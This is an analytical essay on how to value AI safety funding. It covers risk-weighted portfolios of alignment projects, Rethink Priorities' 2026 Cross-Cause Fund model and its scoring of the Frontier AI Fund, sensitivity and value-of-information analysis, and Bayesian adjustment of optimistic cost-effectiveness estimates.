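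There is a further difficulty, which is that extinction can be prevented only once. Suppose several funders together pay for 60 projects like the $100 million example, and the changes in risk add up. The table applies DMREU with the same 3% attitude as before. The figures are chances in a million:

| | Prevents extinction | Causes extinction | Weighted gain | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
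| One project | 55 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 30 |
| 60 independent projects | 1,990 | 39 | 280 | 52 |
| 60 projects that all have the same result | 3,300 | 1,350 | 550 | 1,770 |

All three rows have the same expected value per dollar. If the projects are independent, the successes usually outweigh the backfires, and the portfolio has only about a 6% chance of raising risk. A funder who would reject each project on its own should therefore accept all 60 together. But the portfolio still has only a 0.2% chance of preventing extinction, so pooling reduces the fear of doing harm much more than the fear of achieving nothing. If the projects succeed or fail together, the portfolio is as unacceptable as a single project.

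Buchak makes the same point about correlation for a donor with $200 and two charities. Suppose every $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good, with equal chances. A donor who squares probabilities values giving everything to one charity at 2.5. Splitting the money is worth 2.5 if the charities always do equally well, about 2.6 if their results are independent, and 3 if exactly one of them will do 2 units of good per $100. If everyone else already supports one charity, a cautious donor may do best by giving everything to the other, to hedge the donors' collective bet.

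Greaves and colleagues agree that funders who are cautious about their joint impact won't undermine one another's efforts, but they ask why the group whose impact counts should include only those funders and not everyone. They suspect that including everyone leads back to caring about how well the world goes.

Many alignment projects could fail together because they depend on the same conditions, including whether AI companies adopt the results and who controls the most powerful systems. A funder who relies on the portfolio argument needs projects that would fail for different reasons, such as a new alignment technique, a way to contain models that remain misaligned, and work to get companies to adopt either one.

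## How does Rethink Priorities' 2026 model divide money between AI safety and other causes?

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses a cost-effectiveness model to divide them among eight charitable funds that work on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000. Donor Compass, an online quiz, uses the same model to recommend a split based on a user's moral and factual beliefs. Rethink Priorities' *Donor Compass* page advises most donors to use the default split instead.

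### One AI fund among eight

The model scores whole funds, not research projects. At launch it covered these:

| Cause | Funds |
|---|---|
| Global health | GiveWell All Grants Fund, Lead Exposure Action Fund |
| Animal welfare | EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Navigation Fund's general farm animal fund and cage-free fund |
| Catastrophic risks | Sentinel Bio (biosecurity), Longview Philanthropy's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and Frontier AI Fund |

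The Frontier AI Fund is the model's only option for supporting AI safety, and the model does not score alignment research separately. Rethink Priorities mentions AI policy grants and lobbying for regulation as examples of what the model compares. A donor who thinks research is ten times as cost-effective as lobbying, or the reverse, cannot enter that belief.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* says the team estimates a fund's cost-effectiveness by combining estimates for the work it expects the fund to support. Outsiders can't easily check the mix of work the Frontier AI Fund supports. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* says the fund is private and shares its reports only with donors, which lets it support confidential projects.

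The animal estimates are easier to check. Vasco Grilo asked how Rethink Priorities got its estimate that one charity's cage-free campaigns help 3.6 to 22 hens per dollar. Laura Duffy explained that the team had cut one of two published estimates by 70%, because new money probably achieves less than past money, and then averaged the two. Duffy called the 70% a rough guess. While checking, Duffy also found that the 22 was a typing error and should have been 29.

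### How a fund gets its score

The team simulates each fund's effects thousands to millions of times, in units that suit the fund, such as years of human life or averted years of hen suffering. It summarises the results in a grid of six time periods by eight risk profiles. The periods run from the first five years to everything after 500 years. A risk profile is a rule for reducing the simulated results to one number. The neutral profile takes the average. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* describes others that shrink the best results, multiply harms by five, or do both.

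A worldview then turns the grid into a score. It is a bundle of moral and factual assumptions that includes a risk profile, a weight for each kind of benefit and a factor between 0 and 1 for each period. For each of a fund's effects,

**score = moral weight × sum over the periods of (effect in that period × factor for that period)**

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* applies this to GiveWell's fund. Each $1 million saves 11,706 years of life in the first period, then 910, 325 and 65 in the next three. Multiplied by their factors of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7, these add up to about 12,900. Adding the benefits from less disability and higher incomes raises the total to 20,024.

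The table shows scores for a worldview that counts only humans and gives benefits after 500 years a tenth of their full weight. The scores use data from March 2026, before the launch, so current values may differ.

| Fund | Neutral | Sceptical of the best results |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| Frontier AI Fund | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
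| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | 18,689 | 16,994 |

Rethink Priorities gives the AI fund no money in any of its seven example allocations, which cover budgets of up to $100 million and several mixtures of worldviews. The AI fund scores a tenth as much as the biosecurity fund under the neutral profile and is by far the worst of the five funds under the sceptical one.

### Why the AI fund's score turns negative

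The sceptical profile gives full weight to every simulated result up to the 97.5th percentile, including the worst ones. Above that, the weight drops to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero at the 99.9th.

This discounting heavily penalises projects that rarely succeed. For example, the 2023 model's alignment megaproject has a 1.9% chance of a good effect and a 0.8% chance of backfiring. On average, it lowers risk by about *r*/60, where *r* is the amount of risk a success removes. But all the successes fall within the top 2.5% of results, so the sceptical profile discounts nearly all of them and counts every backfire in full. The project then appears to add about 0.002 × *r* of risk. If the discounting began at the 99th percentile, nearly half of the successes would keep their full weight and the score would be positive again. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the 2.5% threshold is a judgement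 call and that a different one would have changed the results.

The two published scores also allow an estimate of how much of the AI fund's value comes from its best results. If both scores come from the same simulations, the results that the sceptical profile keeps contribute about −2.65 × 10³¹ to the average. The best results, which it discounts, must then contribute about +2.76 × 10³¹ for the two to add up to the neutral score. Because these amounts almost cancel, the AI fund would score below zero even for a risk-neutral donor if its best results were just 4% less valuable. Sentinel Bio's best results would have to lose about 96% of their value for its score to fall below zero.

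The AI fund's best results are worth more than twice as much as Sentinel Bio's, but its neutral score is low because expected harm elsewhere in the simulations offsets nearly all of that value. The assumptions about backfire are therefore decisive, and they are among the hardest to check.

Rethink Priorities says the negative scores arise because the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. This poorly describes the AI fund, whose negative score is about 25 times as large as its positive one. The score is an average, so it can be very negative even if the most likely outcome is no effect.

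### How the model divides extinction risk

How much risk a catastrophe fund can remove depends on the size of the risk it targets and the share of that risk its money removes. Suppose the total risk of extinction is 10%, AI accounts for 70% of that risk and engineered diseases for 20%, and $1 million removes one part in 100,000 of either. The AI fund then removes 0.007 basis points and the biosecurity fund 0.002, so the AI fund is 3.5 times as cost-effective. If AI instead accounts for 60% of the risk and engineered diseases for 30%, the AI fund is only twice as cost-effective.

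Rethink Priorities says that small changes in these shares can shift significant portions of the allocation. For example, Sentinel Bio's published score is less than 1% higher than the nuclear fund's, so if scores are proportional to the size of each risk, raising the estimate of nuclear risk by 1% would put the nuclear fund first. Because of this sensitivity, Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* page gives the split among the three catastrophe funds a lower confidence than the rest of the allocation.

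### Adjusting for transformative AI

AI could also change what the other funds achieve, for example by speeding up medical research or making today's farming campaigns irrelevant. At launch, the team accounted for this by cutting the score of every fund except the AI fund by 40%, including the biosecurity and nuclear funds. Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, said this figure did not come from a rigorous model. He had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and then used his own judgement.

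One commenter, Chris Leong, doubted that ordinary animal projects should get so much money when AI might transform the world. Davis replied that raising the cut to 90% would give the AI fund little more and would lower the total for catastrophic risks. The March scores help explain why the AI fund would gain so little. A 90% cut lowers Sentinel Bio's score to 1.12 × 10³⁰, which is still just above the AI fund's. Under a worldview that gives the AI fund a negative score, no cut to the other funds' scores would put it ahead of GiveWell, because GiveWell's score stays positive however far it shrinks.

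Davis thought the total for catastrophic risks fell because the cut also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. That can't fully explain the drop, because cutting every other fund equally doesn't change how those funds rank against one another. How the model combines worldviews probably matters too.

The current version replaces the single cut with a separate multiplier for each fund. A multiplier below 1 means AI will make the fund less cost-effective, and one above 1 means AI will make it more so. The model accounts separately for the chance that extinction cuts a fund's benefits short. Separate multipliers let the model treat biosecurity differently from animal welfare. Davis had wanted this because some AI catastrophes might involve engineered diseases.

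### Benefits after 500 years

In the data behind these scores, the AI fund produces about 10³¹ years of human life per $1 million in the period after 500 years. If the fund spent $1 billion for each basis point of extinction risk it removed, $1 million would lower the chance of extinction by one in ten million. To reach that figure, the future would have to contain about 10³⁸ expected years of life. Under the 2023 model's default cutoff, it contained about 8 trillion years of life.

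A commenter, Clara Torres Latorre, asked whether the answer would therefore depend on whether a user gives this period zero or nonzero weight. Duffy agreed that it could. Any weight meaningfully above zero gives catastrophe work a very large score, which may be positive or negative. Under the neutral profile, GiveWell would match the AI fund only if the factor for the last period fell from 0.1 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁷. Users asked to enter a number between 0 and 1 are unlikely to choose one that small.

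At launch one factor per period covered every reason for discounting the future. The current version of the model has two:

- The wash-out factor allows for effects that fade over time, or for a future smaller than the estimates assume.
- The cluelessness factor allows for the possibility that a best guess about whether the distant effects are good or bad is arbitrary.

The distinction matters for alignment research because someone might be confident that preventing extinction is good but expect a short future, or expect a vast future but have no idea whether today's grants improve it. However, neither factor changes the ranking unless it is zero or extremely close to zero, because the numbers are so far apart. Halving 10³¹, for example, makes no practical difference to a comparison with 20,024.

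Duffy suggested a discount that grows with each future year, so that the millionth year would count for less than the 501st, but admitted having no good intuition for how large it should be. The estimates also assume a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but later falls. The team made this assumption partly because it simplifies the mathematics and partly because many people in the field believe it. Duffy called it a weakness because the risk may never fall.

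### Combining the worldviews

At launch, the team used 14 worldviews, or sets of assumptions, and gave each a credence, a weight reflecting how plausible the team finds it. Under five of the 14, which together had 30% of the total credence, nothing more than 100 years away counted. Duffy presented this mixture as the safeguard against the far future outweighing everything else.

How well the safeguard works depends on how the worldviews are combined. Rethink Priorities gives an example with $10 million to allocate, 80% credence in the sceptical worldview and 20% in the neutral one. If the money is divided by credence and each share goes to the fund its worldview favours, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. Another method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores across the worldviews, weighted by credence, and gives all the money to the fund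 with the highest average. Sentinel Bio then gets the full $10 million, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far higher than any score GiveWell can get.

Under averaging, the 80% credence in the sceptical view makes a practical difference for the AI fund but not for Sentinel Bio, although Rethink Priorities concludes that it makes none. Sentinel Bio's average score is positive as long as the neutral worldview has more than about 4% of the credence. The AI fund's average is positive only if the neutral worldview has more than 96%, so even a small amount of scepticism makes it negative. The far future can dominate the calculation in either direction.

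The current model uses six combining methods, down from nine at launch. Each method divides the whole budget, and the final allocation is a weighted average of the results. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says the team favours bargaining methods, which treat worldviews like delegates who must agree on a budget. Nash bargaining, the best-known of these, picks the split that maximises the product of the delegates' gains over what each would get without a deal. Multiplying all of one delegate's scores by a trillion doesn't change the split, so a worldview gains no extra influence from the larger scores that come with expecting a vast future.

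### Dividing $200 million

The model assumes a budget of $200 million and allocates it in steps of $2 million. After each step, it lowers the scores of the funds that received money to allow for diminishing returns. In the team's $100 million example, which uses steps of $10 million, $60 million goes to Sentinel Bio and $40 million to the nuclear fund under a risk-neutral worldview. The AI fund would receive money only after the cost-effectiveness of both had fallen to about a tenth of its original level.

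The team last revised the launch allocation on 18 May 2026. Commenters on the announcement put the animal welfare share at 46%, including 13% for the EA Animal Welfare Fund. That left 54%, or $108 million of the assumed budget, to be divided among the AI fund and four other funds covering catastrophic risks and global health. Rethink Priorities expects the split to keep changing as it updates the model.

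Rethink Priorities says the animal share is large because animal campaigns help very large numbers of animals, cost little per animal, and have effects people can observe. It says it didn't put everything into AI because many AI projects are speculative, other charities help people suffering now, and even slight risk aversion favours spreading the money. These are reasonable points, but in the March data even a donor with no risk aversion and a strong concern for the far future wouldn't choose the AI fund.

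The assumed budget is nearly 300 times the size of the first round. That whole round would fit inside a single $2 million step, before any fund's returns had started to fall. The team justifies the larger budget by treating each gift as part of a "megadonor's" combined spending, which does run into diminishing returns. This makes sense if much more money is on its way, or if other donors follow the same split. Otherwise, the fund is spreading a small sum as if the best opportunities were already running out.

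The calculation of diminishing returns has another gap, which Rethink Priorities acknowledges. A fund's cost-effectiveness can fall because its later grants are less likely to succeed or because they are more likely to backfire, and the model treats the two as the same. Suppose a fund has a 20% chance of removing 5 bp of risk and a 2% chance of adding 5 bp, an expected reduction of 0.9 bp. For a worldview that multiplies harms by five, it is worth 0.5. The table shows two ways in which the expected reduction could halve:

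| What changes | Expected reduction | Value if harms count five times |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success falls from 20% to 11% | 0.45 bp | 0.05 |
| Chance of backfire rises from 2% to 11% | 0.45 bp | −1.75 |
| The model's method, which halves the score | 0.45 bp | 0.25 |

The cautious worldview should stop funding in the second case, but the model would continue. This matters especially for AI policy, where many groups try to influence the same governments and one clumsy campaign can damage the others. The model also leaves out such interactions, and Rethink Priorities names AI grantmakers as the clearest case of them.

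### What users objected to

One user who tested Donor Compass was baffled by its question about AI, as was a colleague. The question asks how much priority reducing existential risk from AI should receive over other causes, but the slider sets the cut to every other fund, from 0%, which changes nothing, to 100%, which leaves only AI work with any value. The user couldn't tell what 20% or 50% would mean, and thought the model should already take the effects of AI into account. In the default model, Davis reported, a higher cut mainly takes money away from biosecurity and nuclear work, so someone who moves the slider up out of concern about extinction may end up giving less to prevent it.

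Nick Laing, another commenter, worried that the team's existing opinions could shape the model's results, since building it involved perhaps hundreds of subjective choices. Laing had asked an AI model to rank the team's interests, and concluded that half of the researchers had advocated for animal welfare and that none had a special interest in global health. Davis replied that the researchers Laing had described were not the project's main contributors, that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and that people from every cause had accused the team of favouring the others. He asked critics to identify specific inputs that were wrong, since the team had published them.

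Davis is right that a specific error is better evidence than a researcher's background. But he also said he chose some of the inputs himself, including the methods for combining worldviews and the 40% cut. Neither choice has an objectively correct answer, so critics can't show that either is an error, and the choice of method can decide whether the AI fund gets any money. Laing's concern therefore applies most strongly to inputs like these.

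The team also has financial ties to seven of the eight funds it assesses. These funds belong to organisations that have given Rethink Priorities grants or paid it for research, including Longview Philanthropy, which runs the AI fund. The eighth, Sentinel Bio, does best in most of the worked examples. The team discloses these ties and says its analyses are independent.

Grilo objected that the model leaves out the effects of changes in land use. Cage-free campaigns change how much land people use to grow animal feed, which might affect far more ants and termites than hens. Duffy replied that the team was too uncertain about such effects to include them. Grilo pointed out that the model includes effects more than 500 years away, which are also very uncertain. Laing thought it should include neither kind of effect.

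Duffy defended the difference by arguing that researchers already have methods for modelling extinction risk, and that most people agree human extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad. This is a fair defence of counting the value of survival, but a weaker one of counting a particular fund's effect on survival, because people who agree that extinction would be bad may still disagree about whether a grant makes it less likely. For the AI fund, the team's own simulations provide little certainty about whether its grants do so.

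## Which guesses move the result most?

In Rethink Priorities' 2026 model, changing the attitude to risk from neutral to sceptical can move an entire budget from preventing pandemics to GiveWell's charities, while other settings barely affect the result. Sensitivity analysis identifies the most influential inputs by measuring how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. Funders can use it to decide which guesses are worth checking, but not to determine whether any of them is right.

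### One input at a time

The simplest test changes one input and holds the rest fixed. Hazem did this with the career estimate, which valued safety research at $5.1 million of donations a year. The estimate used a 0.75% chance of extinction from AI. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, put that chance at 0.38% in a tournament whose results appeared in 2023, and using their figure halves the result to about $2.5 million. Hazem concluded that rejecting a safety career would require several sceptical beliefs at once, and that holding them all would be overconfident.

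But moderate changes to several estimates can combine to change the result a lot. Suppose you could donate $500,000 a year, so the career's value has to fall tenfold before donating is better. If you change only the risk estimate, it has to fall to 0.075%, a fifth of the superforecasters' figure. If you change three estimates together, it is enough to lower the risk to 0.35%, the share of risk removed per doubling of research from 5% to 2.3%, and the chance of being irreplaceable from 30% to 14%. Each new value is a little under half of Hazem's, and nobody has measured the last two quantities.

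The size of each change also has to reflect how uncertain the input is. In a model that only multiplies and divides, doubling any input either doubles or halves the result, so changing every input by the same factor makes them all look equally important.

### Splitting the variance

NunoSempere's estimate for the whole AI safety field, which divides the field's cost so far by the risk it has removed, shows how to do this. Taking logarithms turns the formula into addition and subtraction:

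ln(price) = ln(people) + ln(yearly cost) + ln(years) − ln(risk removed)

If the inputs are independent, their variances (a measure of spread) add up. Assume also that each input is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that each range covers the middle 90% of possibilities. An input's share of the total variance is then

**[ln(high ÷ low)]² ÷ the sum of the same quantity for all four inputs**

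The last two columns of the table show the price per basis point when one input is at one end of its range and the others are in the middle of theirs.

| Input | High ÷ low | Share of variance | Price at low end | Price at high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed, 1–200 bp | 200 | 67.4% | $813 million | $4.1 million |
| People, 300–10,000 | 33 | 29.5% | $10 million | $332 million |
| Years worked, 3–7 | 2.3 | 1.7% | $38 million | $88 million |
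| Yearly cost, $70,000–150,000 | 2.1 | 1.4% | $39 million | $84 million |

Yearly cost and career length, which a modeller could look up in payroll records, hardly affect the result. With all four inputs uncertain, the top of the 90% range for the price is about 640 times the bottom. Knowing both the yearly cost and the career length exactly would reduce that ratio only to about 570, while knowing the risk removed would reduce it to 40. SoGive's doubts about pay and career length therefore mattered much less than its doubt about the risk removed, for which NunoSempere had no data.

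Each guess's share of the variance depends on the range chosen for it as much as on the facts, and a variance split can't detect a range that is too narrow. If NunoSempere had been overconfident and given the risk removed a range of 10 to 40 basis points, that guess's share would have fallen to about 12% and the headcount would have appeared to be the main source of uncertainty.

### Mean, median or inverse

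The choice of summary statistic moves the result more than any of the inputs. The table compares the published simulation with the version above, in which all four inputs are lognormal:

| Statistic | Published simulation | All inputs lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean dollars per basis point | $93.8 billion | $394 million |
| Median dollars per basis point | $26.7 million | $57.5 million |
| Inverse of mean basis points per dollar | $7.4 million | $8.4 million |

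The two versions seem to differ mainly in the shape of one distribution. NunoSempere recommends a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, for probabilities. Fitting one to the range for risk removed almost exactly reproduces the published mean of 0.136 basis points per million dollars. This distribution puts much more weight on values extremely close to zero than a lognormal does. Dividing by those values gives prices so large that the true mean price is infinite.

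The $93.8 billion mean therefore depends on which values one run happened to draw, and a run with more draws would probably give a larger number. The published standard deviation is $70 trillion, about 750 times the mean. If the simulation used a million draws, one or two of them account for most of the total.

A funder who wants to remove as much risk as possible should average basis points per dollar. Suppose research is equally likely to cost $10 million or $1 billion per basis point. Spending $1 billion then buys either 100 basis points or 1, an average of 50.5, so the effective price is about $20 million per basis point. Averaging the two prices instead gives $505 million, which wrongly implies that the money buys only 2 basis points. That average is right only for a funder who has promised to buy a fixed number of basis points at any price. The median is no substitute, because it ignores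 how many basis points the money buys in the good cases.

How the estimates are averaged can change a funding decision. NunoSempere publishes both a mean and a median price per basis point for each threshold, but quotes the mean for the ambitious target ($5.4 million) and roughly the median for the ceiling ($3 billion). Averaging basis points per dollar instead lowers the ambitious target to $3.5 million and the ceiling to $1.5 billion. It also lowers the benchmark for existing safety research from its median of $27 million to $7.4 million. A proposal with an expected price of $15 million per basis point would then look worse than existing research, although it looks better when compared with the median.

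One weakness of the right average is that it depends on the best draws. In the lognormal version, the top 5% of draws account for 62% of the expected risk reduction. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern in its 2023 model, even for less speculative projects. Some results too extreme to fit on the model's charts made up a large share of the expected value, so Rethink Priorities suggested that clarifying the extremes might be especially important and neglected.

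Those extremes are awkward to set. If the most risk that the field could have removed is 5% instead of 2%, the expected price falls from $8.4 million to $3.3 million. If you instead lower the bottom of the range from 1 bp to 0.1 bp, the median price rises from $58 million to $182 million, as you would expect from a more pessimistic guess, but the expected price falls from $8.4 million to $6.7 million. This happens because stretching a lognormal downwards also stretches it upwards, beyond the 2% that NunoSempere considered a reasonable limit, and the extra good cases outweigh the extra bad ones.

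### When better information changes the decision

An input can be very uncertain and still not matter, if every plausible value leads to the same choice. Suppose a funder has $100 million and an alternative that removes 2 basis points for certain, at $50 million each. In the lognormal version of NunoSempere's model, safety research removes 11.9 basis points in expectation, so the funder chooses research, even though there is a 53% chance that it will turn out worse than the alternative. (This treats the field's average results as a guide to what new money would achieve, as NunoSempere does.)

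For each input, you can calculate the value at which the funder would switch. You can also calculate what it would be worth to learn the input before deciding. If the funder learned that the field had removed 100 bp, it would fund research as planned, and the information would have changed nothing. If it learned that the field had removed 2 bp, it would switch and gain about 1.5 basis points. Averaging these gains over all possible answers gives the value of the information, which the table converts into the most the funder should pay for it out of the $100 million:

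| Input | When the funder switches | Most it should pay to learn the input |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | Below about 9 bp | $3.5 million |
| People | Above about 5,800 | $0.8 million |
| Years worked | Never, within the range | Almost nothing |
| Yearly cost | Never, within the range | Almost nothing |
| All four | – | $5.6 million |

The value of information depends on the alternative. If the alternative costs $1 billion per basis point, even a disappointing answer would rarely change the choice, so learning all four inputs would be worth much less. The value also depends on whether anyone can find the answer. A survey could count the people in the field for less than $800,000, but it couldn't measure how much risk they have removed.

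Rethink Priorities uses the value of information to justify building models. It argues that with hundreds of millions of dollars to allocate, a 0.001% improvement in how well the money is spent could justify spending $1 million on modelling. The arithmetic is wrong, because 0.001% of $200 million is $2,000. A $1 million model has to improve a $200 million allocation by 0.5% to pay for itself, which is still a small improvement when causes may differ in cost-effectiveness by factors of ten or more.

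### Inputs that move together

The calculations so far treat the inputs as independent, but in NunoSempere's model they probably aren't, because a field with more people has probably removed more risk. The most cost-effective scenarios combine a very small field with a very large reduction in risk, and a positive correlation between the two would make that combination rarer.

If the logarithms of headcount and risk removed have a correlation of 0.5, the median price stays at $57.5 million and the 90% range narrows from a factor of 640 to about 120. But the expected price rises from $8.4 million to about $20 million, because the most favourable draws become rarer. A modeller who ignored the correlation would overstate both the uncertainty and the value of the research.

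Links between inputs can also reverse the sign of a result. Suppose a project is equally likely to affect a future worth 1 unit or one worth 100. A backfire does as much harm as a success does good, and the project has a 70% chance of a good effect on average. The expected value, given that the project has an effect, is half of each stake multiplied by the chance of good minus the chance of harm:

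| Chance of a good effect if the stakes are 1 | If the stakes are 100 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20.2 |
| 95% | 45% | 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = −4.55 |
| 45% | 95% | −0.5 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 44.95 |

All three rows have the same average stakes and the same average chance of a good effect. Testing either input alone cannot reveal the difference between the rows, nor can a variance split that assumes the inputs are independent.

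Some guesses are linked across causes. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a modeller who comes to believe that shrimp have a high capacity for welfare. If the reasons for this belief also support the possibility of digital minds, it could affect the estimated value of preventing runaway AI as well as that of helping shrimp.

### Inputs near break-even

NunoSempere's four inputs are all positive, so no error in them can make the price negative. If a model includes the possibility of backfire, an error in *q*, the chance that an effect is good, can change the sign of the expected benefit. If the harm would be as large as the help, the expected benefit is proportional to 2*q* − 1, which is zero when *q* is 50%.

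Far from break-even, *q* behaves like any other input. Raising it from 90% to 91% increases the benefit by 2.5%. But raising it from 51% to 52% doubles the benefit, and lowering it from 51% to 49% turns the benefit into an equally large harm. Nobody can estimate *q* for alignment research to within two percentage points, so the model gives almost no information about whether the research does good or harm when *q* is near 50%. The other inputs, such as how powerful the project is, then only change the size of that good or harm.

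The variance split can't be used here either, because a negative number has no logarithm. A modeller can still estimate the chance that the sign is wrong. If *q* is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 62%, its average is 51%, so a funder who maximises expected value should go ahead. But there is a 45% chance that the true value of *q* is below 50%, which would make the sign wrong.

Learning *q* first would more than triple the expected benefit, because the funder could drop the project if it was harmful. In a comment on Hazem's post, Mo Putera advised anyone with even slight risk aversion to prioritize finding out whether the project helps or harms. By this calculation, the advice also holds for people with no risk aversion, provided that someone can learn more about *q*.

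### Inputs that go out of date

Hazem assumed that AGI would end the career in about 2033 and credited that date to a January 2026 forecast by the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group replied that no such forecast existed and that the date probably came from a 2023 forecast, which was now quite outdated.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone differs slightly from AGI, but reaching it would eliminate most of what a junior researcher could contribute.

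The field has also grown. Hazem cites a count of about 1,100 people in September 2025, with the technical part growing by 21% a year. If the whole field grows at that rate, it will have about 1,400 people by the end of 2026. If it had always grown that fast, it would have done about 7,300 person-years of research by then, and the total would reach 8,900 by the end of 2027 and 23,000 by the start of 2033.

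The next table shows the results of rerunning the model with these figures. The rerun keeps Hazem's reductions for inexperience, which also count each year after the fourth as 0.8 of a normal year.

| Version | Adjusted years of research | Field total by AGI | Effect relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: graduates in 2029, AGI in 2033 | 1.7 | 15,000 | 1 |
| The same, with the 2026 field size | 1.7 | 23,000 | 0.65 |
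| Graduates in 2029, AGI at the end of 2027 | 0 | 8,900 | 0 |
| Starts in January 2027, AGI in 2033 | 3.6 | 23,000 | 1.36 |
| Starts in January 2027, AGI at the end of 2027 | 0.3 | 8,900 | 0.29 |

Updating the field size lowers the estimate by about a third. Updating the timeline makes the career worthless for a student who graduates in 2029, and cuts its value to about a fifth for someone who starts straight away.

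A funder paying for experienced researchers gets the opposite result. If AGI arrives at the end of 2027, a normal year of research is a larger share of a smaller total and achieves 2.6 times as much as if AGI arrived in 2033. Shorter timelines therefore favour hiring people who are already productive over training students. But the rerun counts only human research, and if AI systems do much of the safety research before AGI arrives, each person's share of the total will be smaller.

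### What Rethink Priorities has published about its 2026 model

When Rethink Priorities launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026, Laura Duffy told a commenter that the team would soon release a more detailed sensitivity analysis. In mid-November, Rethink Priorities said the analysis was still in preparation. It also wrote that its sensitivity analyses show which assumptions affect the allocation most, so it has presumably run some without publishing them.

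It has concluded that beliefs about animals' moral weight, attitudes to risk and doubts about whether anyone can predict far-future effects matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness. It also concluded that small changes in the weight given to invertebrates can shift the animal welfare share substantially, because there are so many of them. A member of the team wrote in Rethink Priorities' *AMA* that slight shifts in beliefs about risk, moral weights or how to combine worldviews could lead to very different conclusions. None of these statements includes a figure for how far the AI fund's share would move.

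Some examples in its guide to the model change one setting and keep the rest, so they work as a partial test. They also show why testing settings one at a time isn't enough. In the $10 million example, the sceptical worldview favours GiveWell and the neutral one favours Sentinel Bio. If the credence in the sceptical view falls from 80% to 30% and the worldviews divide the money by credence, GiveWell's share also falls from 80% to 30%. If the model averages the worldviews' scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything in both cases. The effect of changing the credence therefore depends on how the model combines the worldviews, which a test of credence alone would hold fixed.

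Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* argues that methods for combining moral views give very different results even when the beliefs and facts are the same. A useful analysis would therefore have to vary the method along with the other inputs.

The variance in the results can't yet be fully split among the model's inputs. The team simulates each fund's effects, but most of the inputs are still single numbers, which have no variance. Rethink Priorities planned to add distributions later in 2026. Until then, a variance split would leave out most of the uncertainty about moral weights and other judgements, which the team considers at least as important as cost-effectiveness.

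## Should a funder act on numbers this uncertain?

A sensitivity analysis can show that a grant's estimated value depends mostly on one guess, but the funder still has to decide whether to make the grant. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued against acting directly on such estimates in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose you could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but your wild guess is that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If you rank actions only by estimated value, you let the child drown and fund the research. Karnofsky thought the guess should count for much less than two lives, even if it was as likely to be too low as too high.

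### Why the best-looking grants disappoint

When assessors pick the applications with the highest estimated cost-effectiveness, they get some that are good and some that they overrated, so the chosen applications look better than they are even if the assessors are unbiased. This is called the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the assessors' errors grow. For example, assessors might pick 60 of 800 applications, roughly the numbers in UK AISI's first round. If true cost-effectiveness and the assessors' errors each typically vary by a factor of about three in either direction, the 60 applications with the highest estimates will look about 22 times as cost-effective as a typical one, but will really be only about 5 times as cost-effective.

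The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what you would believe about a project before seeing the estimate. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*₀. The estimate *x* equals the true value *θ* plus an error with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each *θ* after you see *x* is proportional to

exp[−(*θ* − *μ*)² ÷ 2*σ*₀²] × exp[−(*x* − *θ*)² ÷ 2*σ*²]

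This is another bell curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, is where (*θ* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*₀² equals (*x* − *θ*) ÷ *σ*². Solving for *θ* gives

**adjusted value = *μ* + *w* × (*x* − *μ*), where *w* = *σ*₀² ÷ (*σ*₀² + *σ*²)**

Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, worked out this result for GiveWell. Karnofsky's examples use a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10:

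| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate (*w*) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Better evidence can therefore raise the adjusted value more than a larger estimate does. With an estimate of 10 and an error of 3, the adjusted value is 1. Doubling the estimate raises it to 2, while reducing the error to 1 instead raises it to 5.

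Estimates for alignment research differ by factors of ten or more, so it makes sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. Suppose a typical project removes 1 bp of risk per $1 billion, and true values typically vary by a factor of ten in either direction. A modeller estimates that a new project removes 100 bp per $1 billion:

| Typical error in the estimate | Adjusted median (bp per $1 billion) | Adjusted mean (bp per $1 billion) |
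|---|---|---|
| Factor of about 3 | 40 | 68 |
| Factor of 10 | 10 | 38 |
| Factor of 100 | 2.5 | 21 |
| No estimate at all | 1 | 14 |

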